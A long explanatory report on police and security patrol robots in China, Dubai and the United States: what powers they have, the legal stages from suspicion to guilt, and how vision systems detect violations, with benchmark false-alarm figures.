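# Police and patrol robots that stop or question people, and whether machines should judge guilt

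## What would a robot have to decide in order to police a street?

A patrol robot senses a public place, processes what it senses, and does something there that a police officer or guard would otherwise do. Police forces and security companies already use such machines to watch crowds, read number plates and tell people to behave. In Hangzhou, China, a wheeled traffic robot called the T2 picks out e-bike riders without helmets and warns them aloud, but it has no power to arrest anyone, as AsiaOne reported in *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). Some writers expect later machines to stop people, question them and take them into custody. Before a machine can do any of that, its software or a person overseeing it has to decide whether somebody has probably done wrong. A police officer makes several decisions in judging this, and courts hold each of them to a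 different standard.

The usual definition of a robot, known as sense-think-act, has three parts. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari adopt the legal scholar Ryan Calo's version, which describes a robot as a mechanical object that takes in the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. Shape is irrelevant, so the definition covers drones, four-legged machines and rolling kiosks. Acting is the part that matters most for policing. A fixed security camera senses and does little else. Crime-forecasting software analyzes years of arrest records and produces a map, but an officer still chooses whether to drive to the marked corner. In *Policing Police Robots*, the law professor Elizabeth Joh (2016) makes this distinction: such software guides people, whereas a robot can turn its own analysis into physical action. That action can be as slight as speaking a sentence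 through a loudspeaker.

Robots also differ in how much they do alone. A person steers a teleoperated robot throughout, which is how most bomb-disposal machines work. A supervised robot carries out its task alone while a person watches and can step in. The maker of the Hangzhou machines says they move between set positions at a junction without remote control, while traffic police monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. An autonomous robot needs no human input once somebody has set its task, such as patrolling a car park all night. Military writers describe much the same range as a person being in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop.

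These labels describe individual tasks better than whole machines. Isaacs and colleagues note that one robot may need an operator to control it for some jobs, navigate under supervision for others and patrol unsupervised. Joh describes the Chinese AnBot, which could patrol independently but grabbed people with its mechanical arm only when a remote operator gave the command. Any description of a police robot's autonomy therefore needs to specify which decision it covers.

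### Where the proposal came from

The forecast of robot police that newspapers picked up most eagerly came in August 2008 from Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. *Robocops set to patrol the streets by 2084* (Jacques, 2008) reports his prediction that humanoid robots would arrest people by 2084, using their strength and inability to feel pain to hold them. Driverless police cars would arrive by 2070. They would spot a speeding driver, read the number plate, take the fine directly from the driver's bank account and add the penalty points to the licence.

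Warner Home Video paid for the two-month study to mark the release of a *Terminator* television series. Gizmodo's *The Awesome Artificial Face Of Future Crimefighting* still called the report genuine, but its dates deserve little weight, and press accounts of them differed. Goss, in *Control the robots, control the world*, has the humanoids arriving in 2082. Sharkey also expected less than the headlines suggested. ITPro's *Robocops a reality by 2084?* reported that he did not think the machines would be fully autonomous and expected them to do routine work such as drink and drug tests while officers went elsewhere. He worried about the robots' owners, saying "Those who control the robots will control society," and warned of damage to privacy and basic rights once the machines could search linked records of people's tax, shopping and movements.

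Royakkers and van Est (2015), in *A Literature Review on New Robotics*, found that police robots were still experimental, used mainly for surveillance and bomb disposal, and mostly steered by people from a distance. Japanese developers were testing street robots meant to identify suspicious behaviour. One machine on trial, the 100-kilogram Reborg-Q, patrolled shopping malls, airports and hotels, and alerted human guards when it recognised the face of an unwanted visitor. Royakkers and van Est expected robot traffic officers only in the long term, partly because streets are physically and socially messy and partly because panicking or violent people would have to obey the robot. Development of robot traffic officers moved faster than they expected. They expected no armed autonomous police robots in the short or medium term.

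The following year, Joh wrote about robots that use force on people, and one of her scenarios is typical of most later discussion. An autonomous police vehicle patrolling a neighbourhood briefly detains a person "deemed suspicious" so that an officer miles away can question him. Meanwhile, it sends out a tiny drone to collect a DNA sample. The scenario was hypothetical, but Joh thought lawmakers should deal with it early. She favoured a ban on robots that decide for themselves to use a weapon, at least until there were policies on control, security and accountability.

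Others are now more optimistic. Elliott, in *'Robocops' could patrol Britain's streets within three years, police experts say*, reports a talk by Ivan Sun, a professor of criminal justice at the University of Delaware. Sun predicted that robot officers would carry out full patrols in China within three to five years, and that Britain and other Western countries would follow soon after. He described a robot that takes control of a robbery scene, chases the suspect for five miles without tiring and detects a weapon from 100 metres away. But a person or a machine must first identify the right person to chase, which is harder than keeping up the chase.

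### A jar of honey

Suppose that a woman at a street market in an American city picks up a jar of honey, reads the label, slips the jar into her coat pocket and walks off. A patrol robot stands ten metres away. (American law is convenient here because its stages have well-known names. Other countries divide the process in broadly similar ways.)

An officer needs no proof to look at whatever is in plain view on a public street, so the only decision at this stage is where to look. A camera shows a hand, a jar and a pocket, but theft means taking someone else's property without consent and intending to keep it. Lawyers call this intention the mental element, or *mens rea*, a category that also includes knowledge and recklessness. Most serious crimes require some form of it. The woman may have paid ten minutes earlier and come back for her purchase, or she may have been thinking about something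 else.

An officer who has watched all this now decides, alone and usually within seconds, whether it adds up to reasonable suspicion. The US Supreme Court laid the foundation for that standard in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a case that began when a Cleveland detective noticed men taking turns to walk past a shop window and peer in. The officer must have specific facts that suggest a crime, not just a hunch, and be able to explain them to a judge afterwards. The standard is well below "more likely than not", and seeing the woman pocket a jar without going to the cash box would probably meet it. The officer may then stop her, holding her there briefly even if she objects.

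The officer could have asked the woman "Did you pay for that?" without any suspicion, as long as she was free to ignore the question and keep walking. Once the officer has stopped her, she may generally stay silent but may not leave, and the questions are meant to confirm or dispel the suspicion. The stallholder can settle the matter by saying whether she paid.

Say the stallholder shakes his head. To arrest her, the officer needs probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that she has committed an offence. The officer decides this too, but if she stays in custody without a warrant, a judge normally has to review the decision within 48 hours. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) the Supreme Court declined to express probable cause as a percentage. A human officer can decide without a number, but if a machine assigns scores to what its cameras record, an engineer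 or a police chief has to set the score at which it acts.

Probable cause also doesn't oblige an officer to make an arrest. The officer can tell the woman to pay for the honey and go home. This freedom to choose whether and how to enforce a rule is called discretion, and in a case this minor it may matter more than all the law described above. Anyone programming a robot to do the same job would have to write a rule about when to let people off, even if the rule was never to do it.

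If the case goes on, a prosecutor decides whether to charge her. Probable cause is again the legal minimum, but the US Department of Justice says federal prosecutors should also believe that the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict. The local prosecutor who would handle a market theft has wide freedom to drop it. No one decides whether she is guilty until the end, when the prosecution must prove every part of the offence, including what she intended, to a judge or jury beyond reasonable doubt.

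Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so no jury decides whether the evidence proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The outcome depends mostly on earlier decisions by an officer and a prosecutor.

A robot on patrol could still make a judgment about guilt, even though only a court can find someone guilty in law. When the officer takes the woman by the arm, no court has ruled, and she remains legally innocent. The officer claims only to have good reason to believe that she stole, and acts on that belief at once. If it turns out that she had paid, the arrest may still have been lawful. Joh points to the same feature in the law on police force, where an officer's decision has to be reasonable but does not have to be correct.

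A stop or an arrest is therefore already a provisional judgement. It differs in kind from a verdict because it concerns the strength of the evidence and leaves the question of guilt open, but it still has real consequences for the person, who may spend a night in a cell if arrested. The difference matters to designers because software that assesses grounds for suspicion is a smaller undertaking than software that tries a case.

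### What "guilt" can mean

People who argue about machines judging guilt often have different acts in mind. The mildest is flagging, which only marks someone as worth a closer look. When the Reborg-Q alerted a guard to a visitor's face, for example, the guard could glance over and do nothing. How much a flag harms an innocent person depends almost entirely on what happens next.

Holding someone liable for a regulatory offence is a firmer step, but often a simpler one. In a speeding case, the driver's intentions generally don't matter, and a calibrated instrument can measure whether the car was over the limit. The instrument does not show who was driving, so some places send the penalty to the registered owner. This kind of finding is familiar from speed cameras, and Sharkey's self-driving police car would have made the same kind.

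Criminal guilt also depends on the accused's state of mind and any defence they raise, and a conviction can bring prison and a record that lasts for years. A machine's good results on speeding are no evidence that it could judge the case of the honey at the market stall. Radar measures exactly what the speeding rule forbids, but a person can take the honey without meaning to steal it.

People also assign moral blame, which needs no court and has no standard of proof. A transgression is an act that breaks a law or a moral norm, and many acts break only one. If the woman took the honey for a sick child and had no money, she committed a legal transgression that many people would forgive. A man who watches an elderly shopper drop her purse and says nothing has probably broken no law, yet most people would think badly of him. Blame depends on a person's reasons and on what else they could have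 done. An officer who lets the woman off with an informal warning has probably made a moral judgement as well as a legal one, so a robot that took over the officer's discretion would need a substitute for that moral judgement.

### Judging and assisting

Whatever kind of finding it produces, a machine judges when the finding takes effect without a person deciding, and assists when a person decides using the finding as one input among others. By this test, the Hangzhou robots mostly assist. *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) reports that when a robot detects a violation, it records the scene and forwards the file to a police centre, where a human decides what follows. The robots do judge when they give a spoken warning, since no officer approves it first, although the consequence for the rider is brief embarrassment. Sharkey's imagined car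 also judges, and more is at stake because it takes the money before any person has looked at the case.

The test only partly matches the degrees of control. A teleoperated robot cannot judge a stop if a person chooses whom to stop, but a supervised robot may or may not judge it. For example, a robot might block the woman's path unless an officer presses a button within five seconds, while the officer has eleven other screens to watch. If the five seconds run out while he is looking elsewhere, the robot's finding takes effect without a human decision. Joh foresaw something like this in military robotics, where an operator responsible for dozens of machines might have at most a veto.

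Her police vehicle shows how easy the distinction is to miss. The scenario does not specify who "deemed" the person "suspicious", and someone watching from the pavement could not tell. The distant officer may have watched the video and ordered the vehicle to hold the man, in which case the vehicle assisted. Or the vehicle's software may have picked him out and the vehicle blocked his way, with the officer coming on the line only for the questioning, after the man had already lost his freedom to leave.

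## Which robots patrol streets now, and what may they do to people?

The robots on the streets in 2026 do much less than the police vehicle Joh imagined. Most watch, speak and send a file to an officer. A few carry tools for grabbing, shocking or netting a person, but what their makers advertise is easy to confuse with what anyone has seen them do.

### Hangzhou's traffic robots

The best-documented patrol robots are 15 T2s, built by the local company SUPCON Information, which have worked at junctions around Hangzhou's West Lake and in its main shopping districts since 1 May 2026. A T2 is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms, moves on wheels and has two jointed arms for signalling to traffic. In an August interview with Reuters, Cao Hui, who heads the company's centre for unmanned systems, named four violations that the robot's cameras, radar and onboard computer can recognise: riding without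 a helmet, carrying a passenger on an e-bike, stopping a vehicle over a marked line and crossing on foot against the signal. All four are visible on camera and can be identified without working out what the person intended.

When the software detects a violation, the robot gives a spoken reminder that singles the person out by appearance. People's Daily reported in *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) that one robot addressed "the gentleman in black", who had stopped past the line, and he moved back at once. If the person has not corrected the violation after three reminders, the system stores its evidence and sends it to an early-warning centre at the traffic police. The robot cannot fine anyone. A human officer reviews the file and decides whether and how to act, according to the Serbian newspaper Kurir in *Ne pišu kazne i ne hapse, ali sve vide* (2026).

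On this account, no record is kept if a rider backs up when told to. Popa describes a blunter system, in which the robot forwards a record whenever it spots a violation. It matters to the rider whether the police hear about every violation or only those that continue after the reminders. Three reminders also suit some violations better than others. A rider waiting at a red light has time to hear all three, but a pedestrian crossing against the signal may reach the other side before the second.

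Popa argues that the robots lack enforcement powers because Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers and not to their equipment. If that is right, even a T2 that never made a mistake could not legally block anyone's way unless the law changed.

The published warning counts are hard to interpret. People's Daily reported more than 25,000 warnings in the first eight weeks. By August SUPCON claimed more than 170,000, which would mean the same 15 robots had been issuing warnings about six times as fast since late June. Longer shifts may explain the jump. People's Daily reported 647.7 hours of service for the squad, or about 45 minutes per robot per day, while Cao told Reuters that the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. The company may instead have changed what it counts.

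*Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026), published in September by the Italian news agency LaPresse, gives the police's own figures. By then the police had upgraded the robots to turn and follow the traffic. Previously, the robots had watched a junction from a fixed angle and covered only one direction. The police said the squad had dissuaded drivers and pedestrians from more than 230,000 violations, but a count of warnings doesn't measure violations prevented, since some people will have ignored the voice and others may have done nothing wrong. The police also said the robots cut the pressure on officers at the main junctions by 30 to 50% in rush hour, but that figure means little without knowing how they measured pressure.

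SUPCON says that the robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy and have helped to reduce monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify the figures independently, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not respond to it. Reuters also reported that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can still affect the cameras and radar. The accuracy figure does not show how many of the people warned were innocent, because that also depends on how common the violations are. The 40% fall may mean that riders changed their habits, or they may have put on helmets only for the junction where there was a robot and tourists were filming it. Similar junctions without robots would make a fair comparison.

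But a false warning does the rider very little harm. That is probably why a city can run such machines at this scale even though outsiders cannot check the error rate.

### The rest of the traffic fleet

SUPCON says nearly 50 of its robots now operate in about eight Chinese cities, and it expects the number to approach 200 by the end of 2026. Other makers' robots do similar work. HuffPost Greece reported in *Ρομπότ τροχονόμος στη Κίνα* that a humanoid robot being tested in Changsha directs cars, tells e-bike riders to wear helmets and warns cyclists who stray into the car lanes. It does this routine work alone, but police officers handle accidents and altercations. That division makes sense because whoever responds to an altercation has to find out who did what to whom, and the people involved will disagree about it.

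The robot in Wuhu, which wears a police uniform and the badge number R001, also identifies illegal parking and goes to a location on its own when commanded, according to Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026). Another has worked beside officers at a busy junction in Jingzhou since 3 October, according to People's Daily's *Smart traffic police robot directs traffic in Jingzhou, C China's Hubei* (2026).

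Unlike the T2, the DR02 has legs. DEEP Robotics, a Hangzhou company, developed a police version called Hangxing No. 2 with the local traffic authorities. On 1 November 2026 it joined the patrols at four points around the start of the Hangzhou Marathon, which had 36,000 runners. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, lists a laser scanner, a depth camera and a wide-angle camera as its sensors. The robot can walk preset routes and move between guard posts. When its software detects a pedestrian crossing unsafely or a vehicle cutting in, it broadcasts a safety message and makes the standard hand signals. DEEP Robotics (2026) presented the marathon as a model for other large sporting events, with robots taking over repetitive guidance while officers handle emergencies. These descriptions of the robot's abilities come from the company, and one race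 day is a short trial.

Shenzhen may be the first of these cities to go beyond warnings. Since March, a robot in its Bantian district has blown a whistle and made a corrective gesture at helmetless riders and vehicles over the line. According to Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026), the local government said later trials might cover alcohol checkpoints, the first response to accidents and evidence collection. Shenzhen Government Online says more firmly that the authorities plan to have robots help with drink-driving checks. Sharkey expected robots to do this kind of work in 2008. It would be a big change because drivers have to stop at a checkpoint, while riders can ignore a remark about a helmet. How big a change would depend largely on whether an officer or the robot gave the order to stop.

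### Machines built to grab, shock or net someone

AnBot is the oldest of the machines that can use force. China's National University of Defense Technology helped develop the robot, which debuted in Chongqing in April 2016. It is a white upright capsule that many people compared to a Dalek from *Doctor Who*. On paper, it was fairly independent. Popular Science's *China Debuts Anbot, The Police Robot* reports that its developers had programmed it to recognise and record illegal activity, identify fugitives and decide for itself where to patrol.

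Its electric shock tool, like the arm that Joh described, worked only on a remote operator's command, according to both Popular Science and Nextgov's *Chinese Government Unveils 'Security Robot' to Squelch Riots* (2016). (Police in Dallas also kept a person in control when they used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman that July.)

*China's Dalek-like anti-riot security robot attracts widespread ridicule* (Yuen, 2016) describes a public simulation in which AnBot grabbed a mannequin's leg. Chinese internet users doubted it could catch a real person, and one asked whether it could manage stairs. *First Security Robot in Service* (Beijing Review, 2016) reports that the robot went on duty at Shenzhen airport in September 2016, where it answered questions about flights and carried an electric riot fork. Chinese guards use riot forks, which are long poles with a U-shaped end, to pin people at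 a distance. The report dates from the robot's first day or so at the airport, so it doesn't establish whether staff ever used the fork on a passenger or whether AnBot still works there ten years later.

Some reports make wilder claims about the RT-G, a 125-kilogram ball that floats and rolls at up to 35 kilometres an hour. Global Times' *Chinese researchers develop amphibious spherical robot assisting in police patrol* (2024) reports that a team led by Wang You of Zhejiang University developed it and fitted it with net guns, tear spray, smoke bombs and acoustic devices for police use. eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous 'Spherical' Robot Police Unit in Cities* (2026) claims that it can detect criminals and immobilise suspects. heise's *Fighting crime* goes furthest, claiming that when the robot recognises a wanted face, it either informs the police or arrests or incapacitates the person with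 its own weapons. If that were how it worked on duty, a robot in Wenzhou would already be deciding whom to arrest.

There is much less evidence from the street. In late 2024, people filmed an RT-G rolling through a commercial district of Wenzhou beside police officers. In June 2026, eWeek described the patrols as current, but the newly viral videos were from 2024. eWeek says Logon Technology of Shenzhen makes the robot, whereas China Daily's *Hangzhou's spherical robot grabs global attention* (2025) names Rotunbot, a Hangzhou company that Wang founded.

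Reports also disagree about whether a human controls the robot. Global Times wrote that the ball moved without human control. The blog Kowatek concluded from the videos that someone appeared to be steering it remotely, and added that it wobbled in the turns. Both accounts are weak evidence, since one is a blogger's impression of videos and the other comes from a state newspaper. Neither the videos nor the articles document the robot firing a net or spray at a real suspect, so advertising is the only source for whether and how it could choose a target.

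Makers of humanoid robots have started to advertise in a similar way. Zhang mentions that Unitree Robotics unveiled a humanoid in October 2026 that the company says could shield a person from an attacker. This claim also describes a possible use and involves no police force.

### Dubai's driverless patrol

Dubai Police has given its robot a harder recognition task than any of the Chinese traffic machines. The force developed the DPR2, a driverless, four-wheeled electric patrol vehicle intended mainly for residential neighbourhoods, with a company called Micropolis. According to Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026), it compares faces and number plates with lists of wanted people and vehicles, and uses "predictive behavioural analysis" to detect street fights, thefts and people carrying blades. When the software detects something of this kind,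 it alerts the police operations room, and officers respond.

A match between a number plate and a list is fairly unambiguous. A theft alert is much less so, because the camera on a DPR2 would record a hand, an object and a pocket, just as the camera at the market stall did. The officer who receives the alert therefore has to treat it as a reason to look and judge the scene afresh, but may not do so at the end of a long shift.

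The account of these abilities also comes from the force itself, which described them at its stand at the World Police Summit. Dubai announced an ambitious plan in 2017, when it introduced a wheeled humanoid officer and said that robots would make up a quarter of the force by 2030. That deadline is four years away, and an upgraded vehicle at an exhibition is still far from that target.

### Security robots in the United States

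American companies have put robots on patrol for more than a decade, but many customers have since returned them. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports that Proof News, a non-profit newsroom, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company, had won the most contracts and accounted for most of the cancellations.

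Knightscope's robots patrol on their own and collect a lot of data. In Huntington Park, California, the police proposal to the mayor described infrared cameras that read number plates and equipment that can identify smartphones up to 500 feet away, according to Criminal Legal News' *Police Robo Stalkers in a Location Near You*. *What the Watchbot Sees*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says a Knightscope presentation showed how these phone records could be used to track a person. The robot kept its data for two weeks, during which the police could download it. People could also watch through its cameras remotely and direct it to issue parking violations. The robot can record passers-by who have done nothing suspicious, and it does nothing else to most of them.

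New York City posted a Knightscope robot in the Times Square subway station for the overnight shift and let the trial lapse in 2024. Police officers had to escort it constantly, according to hi-tech.ua's *The Ohio State Police decommissioned its K5 robot*. (Despite the title, the Ohio robot belonged to the city of Dublin, not the state police.) San Antonio's airport tried a Knightscope robot for a month and found that it struggled to scan badges and find its way around, and did not respond efficiently to door alarms.

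Dublin learned little from its trial of a patrol robot. The city planned to pay $238,440 for two robots over two years, but the second never went into service, and officials ended the trial in May 2026 after less than ten months. Fox News reported in *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen* that the robot had led to no arrests, criminal cases or tickets, and that the city had collected no other measures of performance. Without such measures, the city cannot tell whether the robot deterred thieves from the parking garage it patrolled or whether no one would have stolen there anyway.

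A robot from Daxbot, an Oregon company, told a man named Adam Pioth to "leave the premises" of a mixed-use campus in Tempe, Arizona. He filmed himself outwitting it and kept coming back. He told Proof News that after a while the robots stopped shouting that he was trespassing and would only pause, look at him and roll slowly on. The robot could not enforce its order, whereas a guard could have called the police or stood in his way.

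In the clearest case of one of these American robots making contact with a person, a Knightscope machine accidentally ran over the foot of a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The company said that the robot had swerved to avoid him and that he had run backwards into it. Because these robots are heavy, they can hurt people even when they are unarmed.

### Drones and robot dogs

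Police also send drones to emergency calls, often to get there before the patrol car. In these "drone as first responder" programs, a force launches the drone from a rooftop or docking station. Chula Vista, California, started one in 2018. Software can fly much of the route, but a trained pilot supervises the flight, points the camera and relays the picture to officers on their way.

The drone usually cannot detain anyone, but it can still affect a stop. Its pilot may describe a man to the officers, who may then arrive already partly suspecting him. The pilot would strictly be assisting, but could be mistaken, because a mobile phone and a small pistol can look much alike from a hundred metres up.

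Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, works similarly. An officer directs it while its software handles balance and footing. Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025) counted three in Houston and one in Las Vegas, and reported that some civil liberties groups fear such robots will make more militarised policing seem normal. New York's police returned theirs in 2021 after a public outcry, though it carried only cameras, lights and a two-way speaker.

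### Has a robot ever detained anyone?

None of the reports on these machines documents a robot deciding on its own to detain a person. The closest is heise's statement that the RT-G arrests wanted people, but it gives no date, place or suspect. A police force could have kept such a case quiet, but the first arrest by a robot would be hard to keep out of the news, since even an argument with a Daxbot has appeared on *America's Funniest Home Videos*.

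The table lists each machine's powers as far as the evidence supports them. The dates are for reported deployments or demonstrations, and some machines may no longer be in use.

| Machine | Place | Date | Degree of human control | Power over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | Hangzhou | Since May 2026 | Supervised; moves and warns alone, while an officer decides on any file | Spoken warning; no fine, stop or arrest |
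| Traffic humanoid | Changsha | Trial, 2026 | Routine work alone; officers take accidents and altercations | Spoken warning |
| DR02 (Hangxing No. 2) | Hangzhou Marathon | November 2026 | Patrols preset routes alongside officers | Spoken warning |
| AnBot | Shenzhen airport | September 2016 | Patrols alone; an operator must activate the shock tool | Electric shock on an operator's command; shown gripping a mannequin |
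| RT-G | Wenzhou | Late 2024 | Accounts conflict: autonomous or remotely steered | Carries net guns and tear spray; no documented use on a suspect |
| DPR2 | Dubai | Exhibited 2026 | Drives and scans alone; officers respond to alerts | Flags people to the police |
| Knightscope K5 | New York; Dublin, Ohio | Ended 2024; ended May 2026 | Patrols alone; people can watch and direct it remotely | Records people and vehicles; cannot detain |
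| Daxbot | Tempe, Arizona | Gone by March 2026 | Patrols alone | Spoken order to leave, with no means of enforcing it |
| Spot | Houston; Las Vegas | 2025 | An officer directs it | Cameras and speaker; officers make any stop |
| First-responder drone | Chula Vista | Since 2018 | A pilot supervises each flight | Video for officers, who make any stop |

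## Can a robot recognise that someone has done wrong?

Hangzhou's robots detect riders without helmets, and Dubai Police say their patrol vehicle can detect a theft. A camera can show that a rider has no helmet, but theft depends on who owns the item, what the owner agreed to and what the taker intended. A robot that accuses people needs some way to establish those facts, or at least software that prevents it from accusing anyone without them.

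### What makes an act a wrong

Lawyers break an offence into parts before they decide whether someone committed it. These are the act itself, such as riding, taking or pushing, the circumstances that make it unlawful, such as the lack of the owner's consent in a theft, and usually a mental element. Even when all of these are present, the person may have a justification, such as self-defence, which makes the act acceptable, or an excuse, such as a threat of death, which removes the blame although the act is still wrong. Moral transgressions have much the same parts, although no statute lists them.

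Riding an e-bike without a helmet is the easy case because a picture contains nearly everything that matters. It can show whether the vehicle is an e-bike, whether it is on the road, and whether the person is riding it or wheeling it along. As with speeding, the rider's intentions don't matter. The rule is the same for everyone who passes, so an engineer can enter it once. Exceptions can be visible too. British law, for example, exempts Sikhs who wear turbans from the helmet rule for motorcycles, and a turban shows in a picture.

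Suppose a man cuts through a bicycle lock with an angle grinder and rides away. Software could not tell from watching him whether this was theft, even if it identified the tool and every movement, because an owner who has lost his key would do the same thing. A thief who has found the key would also look like the owner. Sharper cameras would not help, but a register might, if the owner had recorded the frame number and reported the bicycle missing. Even then, the man may have honestly mistaken the bicycle for his own, which is not theft. Theft in English law also requires an intention to keep the bicycle from its owner permanently, and someone who means to return it commits a separate, lesser offence. An officer would normally ask the man, but he may lie, and detecting lies is another problem.

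Pushing a person is somewhere between the two. If a woman puts both hands on a man's back and he falls to the pavement, they may be friends fooling about, she may have tripped, or she may have saved him from stepping in front of a tram. A three-second clip that begins with the push would leave out the tram. A longer recording from a camera facing the right way would show much of what happened, though no recording would show who had paid for the bicycle.

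People read intentions from movement all the time, but they make mistakes. *IntentVLM* (2026) reports results on IntentQA, a test made up of five-option questions about the intentions behind actions in videos. Human participants chose the right answer about 78% of the time. A thief also has a reason to disguise what he is doing.

Some norm violations cannot be shown in a picture. *NormViz* (2026), a test of cultural norms, used the language model GPT-4o to grade norms by how well an image could show someone breaking them. A norm gets zero points for context if nobody could understand it visually, whatever else the picture included. A norm that depends on the owner's consent would score badly on this scale.

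### From a camera picture to an alert

Most systems that detect violations work in stages. The camera supplies perhaps 25 frames a second. In each frame a detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, draws boxes around the objects it recognises and gives each box a label and a score, such as "person, 0.96" or "helmet, 0.40". A tracker then links the boxes from one frame to the next, largely by position and movement, so that a rider who moves from the edge of the picture to the middle over two seconds is counted as one person. YOLO11 is a common detector and ByteTrack a common tracker. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026) cites both in describing a system for detecting shoplifting.

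A classifier then identifies what the tracked person is doing. To check for a helmet, it may only need to test whether the box marking a helmet sits on top of the rider's head. To detect a push, it needs several consecutive frames, because a single image of a hand on someone's back could equally show a greeting. The classifier usually produces a score, and the software combines the scores from many frames so that one blurred image has little effect. If the combined score passes a threshold, the software sends an alert or plays a warning.

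Errors travel down this chain. If two riders cross and the tracker swaps them, a flawless classifier will accuse the one with the helmet.

Somebody also has to choose the threshold, and research offers little help. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, describe a "decision gap": many studies measure how well a system ranks clips from ordinary to abnormal, but an operator needs to know the score at which to send someone. Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, built a system that searches surveillance footage for investigators, and they set each model's threshold at its tenth-highest confidence score. A reviewer therefore gets about ten frames per model, however many crimes the footage contains. That is reasonable for someone sorting through old recordings, but a patrol robot with the same rule would flag about ten frames per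 model even on a day when nobody did anything wrong. Cavasin and colleagues write that the score is not the probability that a crime occurred, and that a flag only selects a frame for a human to assess.

### Rules, anomalies and questions in plain language

Designs differ most in the classifier. In the oldest design, an engineer writes the conditions by hand, for example that a person is on an e-bike, the e-bike is moving, and the person is not wearing a helmet. Anyone can read such a rule and object to it, and an engineer can usually trace a false alert to the detection box that caused it. This method would suit all four violations that the T2 looks for. It would not suit bicycle theft, because the rule would have to mention the owner's consent, which an object detector cannot detect.

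Anomaly detection doesn't need a list of offences. The software learns what normally happens in front of a camera and flags departures from it, often by predicting the next frame and looking for large errors. Developers like this approach because recorded crimes are rare and ordinary footage is plentiful. But the software detects unusual behaviour, which isn't necessarily wrong. Where everybody walks, it flags a cyclist, a man on crutches or a couple dancing. It also misses offences that are common, such as riding without a helmet at a junction where half the riders do so.

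In 2018 a dataset called UCF-Crime shifted the field towards training systems to respond to particular categories of event. It has 1,900 surveillance videos, about half of them sorted into 13 categories such as robbery, shoplifting and vandalism. One category is "arrest", so a system that has learned the dataset well should flag a police officer making a lawful arrest. The categories also include road accidents and explosions, so only some of the events the system learns to flag are crimes.

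*Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (2026) objects that this approach has reduced anomaly detection to a form of action recognition. What counts as normal depends on the layout and habits of a particular place, which a system trained on general categories tends to miss. The paper calls for a return to models of single scenes. Such a model might well flag a man standing behind a jeweller's shop at four in the morning, when nobody is usually there. That would be worth checking, but he may have an innocent reason to be there, such as a new job at the bakery next door.

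Vision-language models, the newest design, take pictures and a question in ordinary language and answer in words. Cavasin and colleagues gave their models one frame per second and asked, for each kind of crime, whether the frame showed it. A police force could ask about a new offence this way without collecting any training footage. The models can also use context that an engineer would struggle to put in a rule. *EvoVAU* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an act that is wrong only because of a warning sign, and the system it describes ended up with a tool for reading text on the screen.

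However, the wording of a question can hide what makes it hard to answer. Cavasin and colleagues used the same few questions for each crime, including burglary, and changed only the crime's name. Burglary means entering a building without permission in order to steal or commit another crime, but a picture of a woman climbing through a window shows only the entry. The model has to infer her purpose and lack of permission from cues such as a crowbar or the time of day, and people who have locked themselves out also climb through windows.

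### How the systems score

These tests often measure precision, the share of a system's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real events that it flags. A system can easily score high on one and low on the other.

In some of the newest results, Wang and colleagues left a general model, Qwen3.8-27B, unchanged and had a second model write extra tools for it, using 200 practice questions. One of the tools scans for brief events that a sparse selection of frames would miss. On a test called VAU-Bench, the system correctly answered 93% of multiple-choice questions about abnormal events. It correctly judged whether a video was abnormal 80% of the time, slightly less often than a small general model, which managed 83%. It named the kind of event correctly in only 56% of cases.

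The 93% deserves the least weight for policing. The system only had to choose from a list of answers, which a patrol robot would not have, and several much smaller models scored around 90% on the same questions. The 56% is closer to a robot's job, since an officer who receives an alert needs to know whether to expect a robbery or a car crash. On VALU, a benchmark that was not used to develop the tools, the system scored 63%, still the best result in the comparison.

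Cavasin and colleagues measured false alarms more directly. They marked by hand whether the activity in question was visible in each of 5,909 frames from 65 crime videos, then compared four models' results with their marks.

| Model | Flagged when the activity was visible | Flagged when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% |

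The model that caught nearly everything also flagged most of the frames that showed no crime. These frames came from videos that contained a crime elsewhere, which makes the test harsh. On 50 ordinary videos, Qwen2.5-VL, the model that flagged the least, flagged fewer than one frame in a thousand, though InstructBLIP still flagged 42%. The four models are small and date from 2023 to early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 could do. Looking at single frames also handicapped them. Qwen2.5-VL flagged anything in only 23% of the shooting videos, probably in part because a shot can fall between two sampled frames.

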